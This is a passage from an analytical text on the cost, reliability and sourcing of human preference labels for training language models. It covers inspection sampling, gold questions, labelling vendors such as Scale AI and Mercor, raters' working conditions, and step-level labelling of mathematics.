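The researchers also split the task into two stages. In the first, raters check a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The answer is labeled safe only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, raters see the safety labels and rank the answers. If they think a label is wrong, they can flag it, and the researchers re-examine any comparison that depends on it.

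Under the guidelines, raters ignore law and morality when judging helpfulness, so if someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, a detailed plan ranks above a refusal. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and one that also explains the legal risks should rank higher still.

Over two months, agreement in the quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, or about 25 percentage points between the midpoints. It rose by about 15% after the switch to two stages, which accounts for about 10 of those points if the figure is a relative increase and 15 if it means percentage points. The rest presumably came from daily questions, practice, and raters learning what the researchers would accept.

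Splitting a judgment into narrower questions has limits. About 28 raters labeled the group's next dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), using 19 categories and AI assistance. More categories meant more overlap, for example between economic crime and white-collar crime, and raters still assigned categories inconsistently.

### One preference or two

Dai and colleagues tested the separation of helpfulness from harmlessness by asking raters for a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training. Raters agreed with each other on 61.65% of these comparisons, against 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The share of labels the researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%, low enough that many batches would have failed inspection.

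With one overall preference, each rater has to decide how much safety is worth in lost helpfulness, and people weigh this differently. With two, the developer decides later. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons and a second model, the cost model C, on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The language model then learns to maximize

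average R − λ × average C

where training raises the weight λ when the average cost exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it when the answers are safe enough. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the group's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Separate labels can also save money later. A lab that changes its priorities can adjust the limit on harmfulness and retrain on its existing data instead of buying new labels.

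### What a 10% sample can detect

AIJet's quality team first reviewed every item in each finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to support a rejection, which gave AIJet some protection against one person's unusual opinions.

Checking only a sample can pass a bad batch or fail a good one. Suppose a batch has 1,000 labels and the researchers check 100, so the batch passes with ten disagreements or fewer. The table shows how often the batch would pass, depending on how many of the 1,000 labels the researchers would have agreed with.

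| True agreement in the batch | Passes with 100 checked | Passes with 300 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost never | almost never |
| 85% | 9% | under 1% |
| 88% | 32% | 12% |
| 90% | 58% | 55% |
| 92% | 84% | 95% |
| 95% | 99% | almost always |

Bad luck can't explain the failures in the first two weeks, because batches at 60–70% have almost no chance of passing. Chance mattered much more by the end, when a batch at 85% would still pass about one time in eleven and one at 92% would fail about one time in six. If a vendor's work ranges from 88% to 92%, many rejections would be weak evidence of which batches were worse.

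Setting the sample size as a percentage also makes small batches hard to judge. With 200 labels, the researchers could check as few as 20, and a batch at 85% would pass about 40% of the time. A minimum number of checks would be a better contract term than a percentage.

Inspection also takes researchers' time. A question and answer together average about 75 words, so checking one safety label might take 30 seconds. Checking 10% of the 333,963 labels would then take about 280 hours, not counting second opinions, rejected batches or checks of the rankings.

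Raters agreed with each other less than 90% of the time, even though their labels had passed inspection. In the full dataset, they agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Both comparison figures are well below the roughly 73% in OpenAI's projects. The safety figure is about what one would expect if each rater chose the right label 90% of the time and their errors were independent, since two such raters would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. By the same calculation, 62% agreement means that each rater matches a common answer only about 75% of the time.

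The inspections may therefore have focused on the safety labels. Or researchers may have approved rankings that looked reasonable, even when they would have produced different ones on their own. A buyer who wants to measure agreement should have inspectors label the sample before seeing the rater's choices.

### Gold questions and bonuses

Software can mark answers to gold questions, so the buyer can use them to test raters without a new inspection each time. If 70 raters each answered 100 gold questions, the buyer would get 7,000 marked answers but would still pay for the raters' time.

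To work out how many gold questions are needed, suppose a rater judges a share η of items carefully and guesses on the rest. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this model, with 95% as an example of a target for η and 80% as a level that might bring a penalty. If careful answers to gold questions are always right and guesses are right half the time, the expected score is (1 + η)/2, which is 97.5% when η is 95% and 90% when η is 80%.

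| Gold questions | Errors that trigger a warning | Careful rater warned | Careless rater missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 9% | 39% |
| 50 | 3 or more | 13% | 11% |
| 100 | 6 or more | 4% | 6% |

Twenty questions miss too many careless raters, but 100 separate them from careful raters fairly well. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends a few tens to a hundred.

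Ordinary comparisons are much less efficient for this purpose because careful people disagree about them. The expected agreement with an expert is (1 + cη)/2, where c is 1 if every answer is obvious and falls towards 0 as comparisons get closer. If fully careful raters would agree with the expert 73% of the time, c is 0.46. The careful rater then scores 71.9% and the careless one 68.4%, and telling them apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 1,900 comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives a more optimistic 100 to 500 per rater for three real datasets, but this is a lower limit that assumes the inspector knows how people in general would divide on each comparison. Even that is a lot of checking for a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, and an expert with time to do it could label the data instead.

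Gold questions have to look like normal work, or raters can save their effort for them. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this on 90 people from the research platform Prolific, who judged nine pairs of answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Two of the nine were gold questions, and answering both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half of the raters, the gold questions looked like the rest, and those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven questions, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the other half, the gold questions told them which response to select, and the gap was smaller (90.3% against 83.3%). With only 45 people in each group, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

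The same researchers suggest using a reward model to find comparisons with a clear answer, then having experts check them. These comparisons can show which annotators are paying attention, but not which ones judge difficult cases well. They also need regular replacement, as OpenAI found in 2019 when its gold questions stopped resembling the model's new output.

Buyers can also show raters some comparisons twice, which doesn't require an expert or penalize unusual tastes. If a fully careful rater repeats the same choice 95% of the time, it takes about 220 repeated comparisons to tell the two raters in the example apart, compared with 1,900 checked by an expert. Repeats can catch guessing, but they miss raters who use a consistent shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer.

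Test results can also determine pay. The usual scheme is a fixed bonus for passing, which is easy to explain but gives people no reason to do better than the pass mark. In the economic model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater who is sure to pass reduces their effort until the risk of failing starts to matter. With n test items, the buyer's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus, and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the score. Going from 25 test items to 100 would cut the loss by a little under 60% with a fixed bonus and by 75% with steadily rising pay. These are theoretical rates, and real raters may not calculate so carefully.

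AIJet also needed 90% agreement for acceptance. Its agreement levelled off at 88–92%, as the theory would predict for a firm that gains nothing from a higher score. That range may also be the highest agreement two groups of people can reach on this task.

### Whose judgment the labels record

When researchers reject work until it matches their own answers, the data can end up reflecting their opinions. About 130 of 200 candidates had already failed the entrance test, some perhaps because they judged harm differently. Those who passed then had to learn the researchers' view of contested subjects.

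Raters also had to learn the researchers' mistakes. In one example in the guidelines, a user asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt. The model says yes, as long as the user controls other sources, and the guidelines call this an unsafe error. But 4,000 milligrams is 4 grams, which is below the World Health Organization's limit of 5 grams a day for adults. The writers may have been thinking of sodium. A rater who knew the limit and labeled the answer safe would have lost marks.

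Ji, Liu and colleagues reply that they did not demand complete agreement, partly because this could introduce more of their own biases, and also because it would have been unrealistic and too expensive for the vendor. This is only a partial answer, since a rater who consistently disagreed on 15% of labels would still fail most inspections. The researchers also acknowledge that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, and they planned to recruit more widely.

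The objection is weaker for safety labels than for comparisons. A developer has to decide what its model may say about drugs or guns, and the model becomes unpredictable if raters apply that policy differently. But choosing the more helpful of two acceptable answers is often a matter of taste, and the researchers have no special authority over taste. The low agreement on rankings suggests that much of this disagreement remained after inspection.

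In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined such disagreements in two datasets with several judgments per comparison. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements the researchers classified, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Some disagreements had several causes. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify them, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

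Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. A reward model that predicts a range of scores was better at identifying disputed pairs.

Keeping disagreement may also improve safety training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to gender-related prompts, some of them from BeaverTails. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. But the full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, so it also provided about three times as much training data, which could explain part of the gain.

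Not all disagreement is worth keeping, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record no real preference, because the rater had none before being asked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, and that clear labelling rules improved the models substantially.

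*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) offers a practical way to remove labels that contradict themselves while keeping differences in how people grade the same answers. In BeaverTails, ranking an unsafe answer above a safe one is such a contradiction, and software can catch it at almost no cost. Preserving disagreement about the remaining comparisons costs more, because the buyer needs several judgments of each pair.

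## Buying preference data from vendors

The BeaverTails researchers could meet their labelling firm in person, and they kept working with it after rejecting two weeks of its work. Many labs instead buy from large vendors that serve several competing labs at once, often for only a few weeks at a time. The buyer pays the vendor's margin on top of the raters' wages and depends on people it did not choose and may never speak to.

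### A six-week contract

Lambert outlines a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers preference data in six weekly batches. At the rates in the earlier base example, a labeled comparison costs $4.50 before any rejections, so the contract would buy about 111,000 comparisons, or 18,500 a week. Labeling and checking them would take 62 people working 30 hours a week.

The lab first has to get a vendor to take the order. Vendors can organize a limited number of raters, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Lambert compares the process to getting the latest NVIDIA chips, where it also helps to know the right people. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so later orders may cost more than the trial order.

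Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Others have advertised companies as customers without ever working for them, so famous names on a vendor's website are weak evidence of quality. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the resulting material openly, which may be one reason so little human preference data is public.

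After signing a contract, the lab and the vendor agree on dates and on guidelines, including priorities and awkward cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the lab has to book raters weeks ahead.

The lab uses the first deliveries for calibration. It reads the labels, finds where raters misunderstood the guidelines, and asks for changes. Lambert expects labs to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how this could affect the price.

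| Illustrative case | Usable comparisons | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% usable every week | 88,900 | $5.63 |
| 30% usable in week 1, 50% in week 2, then 80% | 74,100 | $6.75 |
| The same, but weeks 1 and 2 deliver only 5% and 10% of the order | 82,800 | $6.04 |
| 50% usable every week, because nobody corrects the fault | 55,600 | $9.00 |

Small early batches save money, but the vendor then has to expand quickly. In the third case, the vendor needs about 19 people in the first week and 79 from the third week on. Most of the 79 would start after calibration, and some would repeat mistakes the first group had just stopped making.

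The goal is for the data to visibly improve the model by week 4 or 5. This requires the lab to train a reward model on each delivery, train the language model against it, measure the result and tell the vendor what to change, all before the next one or two batches arrive. A lab that is still writing its training code cannot do this. If its first test takes three weeks, half the order arrives before the vendor hears about a fault that only training would reveal.

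According to Lambert, a team buying preference data for the first time may reach the final weeks of collection with its evaluation scores barely changed, and still have to collect comparisons between answers from models it does not trust. Even if the labels are accurate, they compare answers that the lab no longer wants its model to give.

Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so postponing the remaining batches can leave people without work. In the example, a two-week pause would leave 62 people short a total of 3,720 hours, worth about $112,000 in wages. The vendor can pay them to wait, leave them unpaid, or move them to another customer. If it moves them, the lab may get different raters when it returns and have to calibrate again.

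Buying written demonstrations is less rushed than buying preference data, because demonstrations don't depend on the current model's answers. Lambert thinks labs probably spend millions of dollars on preference datasets that never contribute to a final model, and he considers this a normal cost of doing business. His account draws on his experience buying data while the field was changing quickly, and he notes that larger contracts can be very different.

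### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A buyer can also lose its vendor for reasons unrelated to the labels. Scale AI, which had supplied OpenAI's raters since the 2019 project, was one of the largest vendors when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) puts the price at $14.3 billion. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

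Google, Scale AI's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, but was talking to other vendors within days of Scale's deal with Meta, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Verdict, citing the same report, puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, of which $150 million, or about 17%, came from Google.

Meta's shares carried no votes, according to R&D World, but a rival's stake in a vendor could still worry Google. A vendor handles a lab's prompts, guidelines, and answers from unreleased models, which together give a fairly good picture of what the lab is trying to improve.

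Elon Musk's company xAI also planned to leave. OpenAI's motives are less clear. Right after the deal, its finance chief signalled that it would keep working with Scale, but heise online's *After Meta entry*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had decided several months earlier to pull back. The deal may have sped up a change that was already under way.

The newsletter ARPU quotes claims that demand tripled overnight at one competing vendor, Handshake, and that another, Labelbox, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. Both companies had an interest in reporting high demand, but Google's business alone was large enough to strain the market. If two thirds of Google's $200 million went to raters earning $30 an hour, it would pay for about 4.4 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 3,000 people at 30 hours a week. A lab with a $500,000 order would have been competing for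 raters with a customer spending 400 times as much.

Scale cut 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, a month after Meta's investment and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, explained that the labelling business had hired too many people too quickly, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. Scale's finance chief later insisted that it still did business with all its customers, but CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI were missing from the customer list on its website.

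Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) calls 2025 the company's biggest year for revenue, with more than $1 billion in new business. That figure combines data with software applications, and Scale had also won large military contracts, so a lab cannot use the total to judge whether the labelling business recovered.

### Surge AI and Mercor

Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, more than Scale. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 and ran it without outside investors until at least mid-2025, which made it attractive to labs that worried about a rival influencing their vendor. Surge is known for preference data from skilled raters. It had only about 110 employees in 2025 but had contracted with more than a million raters over the years, so it must rely heavily on software to supervise them.

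Mercor grew even faster. It started in 2023 by matching engineers with technology companies, then switched to supplying professionals who produce training data. The Information obtained financial documents in July 2026 showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

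Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. A Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, which would be roughly $409 million in six months. That would leave $205 million for everything else, so a customer would pay about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a worker, the same multiple as in the base example.

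Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The table applies these margins to the base example, assuming that all direct costs are pay for labelling and checking.

| Gross margin | Price per dollar of direct cost | Cost of a usable comparison |
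|---|---|---|
| 27% (2025) | $1.37 | $5.14 |
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $1.49 | $5.60 |
| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $1.85 | $6.94 |
| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $2.27 | $8.52 |

Buyers may never see such increases. Mercor made the forecasts while seeking investment, and it expects part of the gain to come from a change in what it sells. Besides answer ratings, it offers tests of AI systems and simulated workplaces for them to practise in, which may have higher margins. But a higher margin on the same work would have to come from higher prices, lower pay or less checking.

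Mercor's rapid growth is a more immediate concern for quality. Its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $500 million in September 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026. If revenue per worker stayed the same, at least three quarters of the people working in June had joined since September. A lab that ordered from Mercor in both periods probably got two largely different groups of raters.

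In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The investors include NVIDIA, which builds its own language models. But the whole round amounts to less than 4% of the company, so no investor could have used it to buy a share close to Meta's in Scale.

Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that AI labs have been the main buyers of expert data so far. Mercor now wants to sell more to ordinary businesses and, according to 茄子's summary, expects labs to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. This would make Mercor less dependent on a few labs, but those labs would have to compete with banks and software companies for its best people.

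### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, attackers stole passwords and other credentials by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

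According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the Mercor breach exposed source code, a user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The labs were also worried because, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers choose their data and instruct their raters. Such instructions are expensive to develop, as the BeaverTails team found, and a competitor with a copy could skip most of that work.

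Meta paused its work with Mercor, as Wired first reported and a Meta spokesman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's article, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026), also reported that Meta was investigating. The work had still not resumed in July. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running.

The pause did Mercor no obvious financial harm, since its revenue continued to rise. A customer that stops mid-contract may suffer more, because it has to find another vendor, agree on guidelines and calibrate new raters. On Lambert's timetable, the new data would start improving the model only in the fourth or fifth week, when the answers from the interrupted contract would be at least a month old.

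A lab can protect itself by using two vendors from the start, though this means paying for calibration twice and storing its guidelines with two companies. It also has to check for differences between the vendors, such as the ones Meta found with Llama 2.

Labs can instead employ raters directly, which some began looking into after the Scale deal. Without a vendor's share, the work in the $500,000 example costs about $333,000. But the lab then has to pay the 62 raters even when it has no work for them, and their wages come to $2.8 million for a 50-week year. The lab would have to replace five or six such contracts a year to save money, and more once it paid for managers and software. For a lab that buys data once or twice a year, a vendor is cheaper despite the markup.

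### Work that starts and stops

Vendors can offer labs this flexibility because most raters are contractors who earn nothing between projects. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, follows several people who worked for Mercor. Most of them used false names because they feared losing their work.

One of them, Katya, joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This time she rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, which is closer to preference labelling. New tasks appeared at half an hour's notice, and everyone rushed to take them before they ran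 out.

That project soon ended as well. The next resembled her first, but the tasks were harder, the time allowed was the same and the pay was $8 an hour lower. Almost all the workers interviewed said requirements rose over the life of a project while time limits and pay fell. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similarly precarious conditions even for specialists, some of whom earn $150 an hour or more.

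Mercor's figures suggest its work is intermittent for many people. The company says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and Foody says its network has more than five million. If the weekly number held throughout the first half of 2026, contractors received an average of about $525 a week. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement Katya answered, that is less than 12 hours of work a week.

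*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found similar problems among American data workers at much lower pay. It surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for this time. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective hourly wage to $11.76.

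The respondents did many kinds of data work, and both organizations campaign for better conditions, so the percentages may not apply to preference raters in general. But two findings bear directly on label quality. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained to do. More than half of those who had a target time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

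Turnover makes training harder to justify. Suppose a rater needs eight hours of paid training at $30 an hour, which costs the buyer $360 after the vendor's markup. At 12 comparisons an hour, a rater who works 30 hours a week for six weeks makes 2,160 comparisons, and training adds 17 cents to the cost of each. If the project ends after 12 hours of work, the rater has made only 144, and training adds $2.50 to each. A vendor that expects sudden cancellations therefore has good reason to keep training short.

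The lab also has less time to learn which raters are good. In two weeks a rater makes about 720 comparisons. If 10–20% of them come from a shared pool, the lab has only 72 to 144 to judge that rater by, too few to separate good raters from weak ones reliably. The raters lack information too. Katya and her colleagues did not know which company they were working for or what it would do with their answers, so they had little to help them decide when the guidelines were unclear.

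Time pressure can distort a vendor's records too. Another worker, Chris, had to run a program called Insightful, which timed his work to the second. He was afraid of being dropped for slowness, so he turned it off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its limit. His recorded times were therefore shorter than the time he had spent. A vendor that used such records to set the next limit would make it too short for anyone who recorded all their time.

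The software also prompted Chris to confirm that he was still working if he went several minutes without typing. Comparing carefully can take several minutes of reading and little typing, so a conscientious rater could easily look idle.

### Contractors or employees

In May 2025 a worker filed a proposed class action against Surge AI in a California state court, alleging that the company wrongly classified its raters as independent contractors instead of employees. By November 2026 there had been no public ruling or settlement.

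The recent cases against Mercor mostly concern the exposure of contractors' personal data in the breach and the way Mercor collected and used that data. Bindley counted at least seven class actions in the weeks after the breach. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. The cases could be expensive for the company, but they would not decide whether raters are employees.

A ruling that annotators are employees could raise the price of labels. American employers owe payroll taxes on wages and may have to pay for time spent waiting at their request. If a vendor had to pay for eight hours of waiting on top of 29 hours of work, its wage bill would rise by 28%. At the same markup, the price of a usable comparison in the base example would go from $5.63 to $7.18. With three hours of waiting, the price would be $6.21.

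A vendor that paid raters for time spent waiting for work would lose money whenever it recruited more people than it could keep busy. It would therefore have a reason to hire fewer raters, give each of them steadier work and charge customers for cancelling at short notice. Some labs would find this inconvenient, but in return their raters would have more time to learn the guidelines.

### Raters who use chatbots

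All the data vendors in the feature forbid workers to use AI because they are selling human judgment, but some workers use it anyway. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail to handle, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded artificial and rewrite it if it did.

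One person's account of a writing task doesn't show how common it is for annotators to use chatbots. Vendors have little reason to publish figures, though employees of data companies described filtering out AI-written work as a constant battle. Choosing between two answers is even easier to hand over to a chatbot than writing, and the annotator's click leaves no text to check for signs of AI use.

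Labs often use AI judgments deliberately, but then they know which labels came from a model and pay much less for them. Undeclared ones can mislead a buyer who relies on agreement rates. Suppose human raters agree with each other 73% of the time, and 30% of raters secretly use the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer and agrees with people 73% of the time. The overall agreement rate is then

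0.3² × 1 + (1 − 0.3²) × 0.73 = 0.754

The data appears slightly more reliable, although almost a third of it contains no human judgment. Gold questions don't help much in detecting chatbot-generated labels, because a good chatbot will usually answer them correctly. The chatbot may also be consistent enough to pass when the buyer repeats a comparison.

Written explanations give a checker more evidence, but software that detects chatbot text makes mistakes. Suppose chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 explanations, and the software catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 135 explanations, and honest raters wrote 45 of them, or a third. If chatbots wrote only 20 of the 1,000, almost three quarters of the flagged explanations would be honest. A vendor that dismissed people on this evidence alone would lose many of its trained raters.

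Having a person investigate each case is fairer but slow. At ten minutes each, 135 cases take 22.5 hours. The original 1,000 comparisons took about 83 hours at five minutes each, so the investigations add 27% to the labelling time.

Vendors say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and catch cheating. It failed to catch the retail specialist, who switched it off, and it also creates a security risk. The material allegedly exposed in the Mercor breach included screenshots of workers' computers, which could show a customer's prompts and guidelines as well as a contractor's private information.

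The money might be better spent on regular video calls in which a checker asks each rater to explain a few recent choices without notes. With 62 raters, a 15-minute call every two weeks would take about 93 hours of checkers' and raters' time over a six-week contract, or less than 1% of the total labour. A rater who had copied a chatbot's choices could still bluff, but would find it hard to keep doing so. The calls would also reveal honest misunderstandings, which the lab needs to find anyway.

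The buyer's price also matters. Cutting a task from eight hours to three and a half reduces its wage cost by 56%, which looks like a large saving if the work still passes inspection. In the retail specialist's case, the customer then paid for three and a half hours of human expertise and received text a chatbot had helped write.

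## Specialist raters and slow judgments

The base example allows five minutes per comparison, enough to read two everyday answers and pick one. Checking whether an answer is true can take much longer, and in some subjects only a specialist can do it. OpenAI had this problem with slow checking in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that a comparison took about ten minutes, more than five times as long as for OpenAI's book summaries.

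### Ten minutes per comparison

The researchers had already made the raters' task easier by requiring WebGPT to quote passages from the pages it used. Raters judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, instead of researching the truth themselves, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective.

In the full procedure, raters assessed the sources, marked the claims in both answers, compared the answers on several qualities and then gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, OpenAI required the full procedure on only 10% of comparisons and required just the verdict on the rest. It trained the reward model on the verdict alone, and merged "much better" with "better". Using the other annotations as extra training targets didn't significantly improve the model's accuracy. They were mainly useful for making raters look carefully before they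 decided.

Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. These rates are about the same as in OpenAI's summarization project. The extra minutes kept agreement at its usual level on a harder task.

OpenAI hired 56 contractors for the project, 10 through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. They produced 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations in roughly 5,100 hours of work, with each demonstration taking about 15 minutes. Five people supplied about half of the data. If everyone worked at the same speed, those five put in over 500 hours each and the other 51 averaged about 50 hours.

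Testing raters who contribute little is expensive when tasks are slow. The WebGPT researchers completed about 100 tasks themselves for every rater to repeat. At ten minutes each, those tasks take almost 17 hours, a third of the total hours worked by the average rater outside the top five. A lab with slow comparisons therefore has good reason to keep a few raters for a long time, although losing one of WebGPT's top five would have cut output by about a tenth.

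### Labelling mathematics one step at a time

A rater checking a long mathematical solution can stop at the first mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress).

For its PRM800K dataset, OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step-level labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The discarded labels were used for quality control or came from tasks that raters couldn't complete. At an assumed 30 seconds per step, the whole collection would have taken about 9,000 hours.

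The first design wasted much of the raters' time. At each point in a solution they judged several possible next steps, many of them nearly identical, and could write their own if all were wrong. Some solutions continued for many steps that were reasonable but made no progress. After about 40,000 labels, OpenAI switched to showing complete solutions and ending the task at the first wrong step. Marking where the mistake occurs adds little work, because a rater without an answer key has to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

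Before joining the second phase, raters had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. OpenAI then mixed 10 to 20 more gold problems into each round. It removed raters whose work quality fell too far and used common mistakes as teaching material.

The larger saving came from choosing which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, the current reward model scored many solutions, and OpenAI sent raters the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong final answer. A computer can check final answers at almost no cost, and a wrong answer in a high-scoring solution usually means the reward model misjudged at least one step. A random sample would have included many solutions with obvious errors, which would have taught the model little.

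Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes each label 2.6 times as useful. If so, 800,000 selected labels were as useful as about 2.1 million random ones. The estimate comes from a simulation in which their largest reward model labeled data for smaller ones, because testing this with people would have cost too much. In that simulation, they got no benefit from retraining the selecting model between rounds, a step OpenAI had used in the real collection.

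When the finished reward model picked the best of many attempted solutions, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. The second model needed no human labels, so the nine-point gain over it is roughly the benefit of human labelling. The two reward models learned from different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

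### What replaced hand-labelled steps

Researchers soon found a way to label the steps of a solution without raters. In *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies this method to problems with images, a model completes the solution many times from each step, and a computer counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed after step three but only one succeeds after step four, step four probably contains a mistake.

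The method also makes errors, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one when the rest of the problem is hard. *Athena* (2025) reduces these errors by having both a weak and a strong model finish each solution and keeping only the steps on which their labels match. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a newer approach that gets step labels from formal verification software, and proposes replacing learned step graders with programmed checks wherever possible.

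People now mostly audit such labels. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), researchers checked 450 automatic labels on reasoning about software tests and corrected 46, or about 10%. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labeled the steps of a system that searches for information before answering. The research team checked 50 of the system's runs and agreed with 84% of the labels. A second audit, by a more advanced model, found strong agreement on final answers (a kappa of 0.82) but almost none beyond chance on whether an intermediate thought added anything useful (0.12).

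Having people audit 450 labels instead of producing 800,000 removes nearly all the cost of human labor. But counting successful endings only works when a computer can check the answer, which is rarely possible for a legal opinion or a treatment plan.

### Specialist pools at NVIDIA

For questions without such an answer, NVIDIA paid specialists to compare whole answers. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has four parts and contains three to five judgments per comparison, from a total of 6,400 raters.

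| Part | Requirement for raters | Comparisons | Average answer, in characters | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None beyond the usual screening | 18,638 | 1,734 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 1,700 | 0.894 |
| Code | Software engineering experience | 8,857 | 2,101 | 0.897 |
| Other languages | Fluency | 8,063 | 1,157 | 0.857 |

NVIDIA removed a comparison if any rater marked both answers as invalid. It calculated the kappas after filtering, so we can't tell from them whether specialists disagreed less than generalists to begin with.

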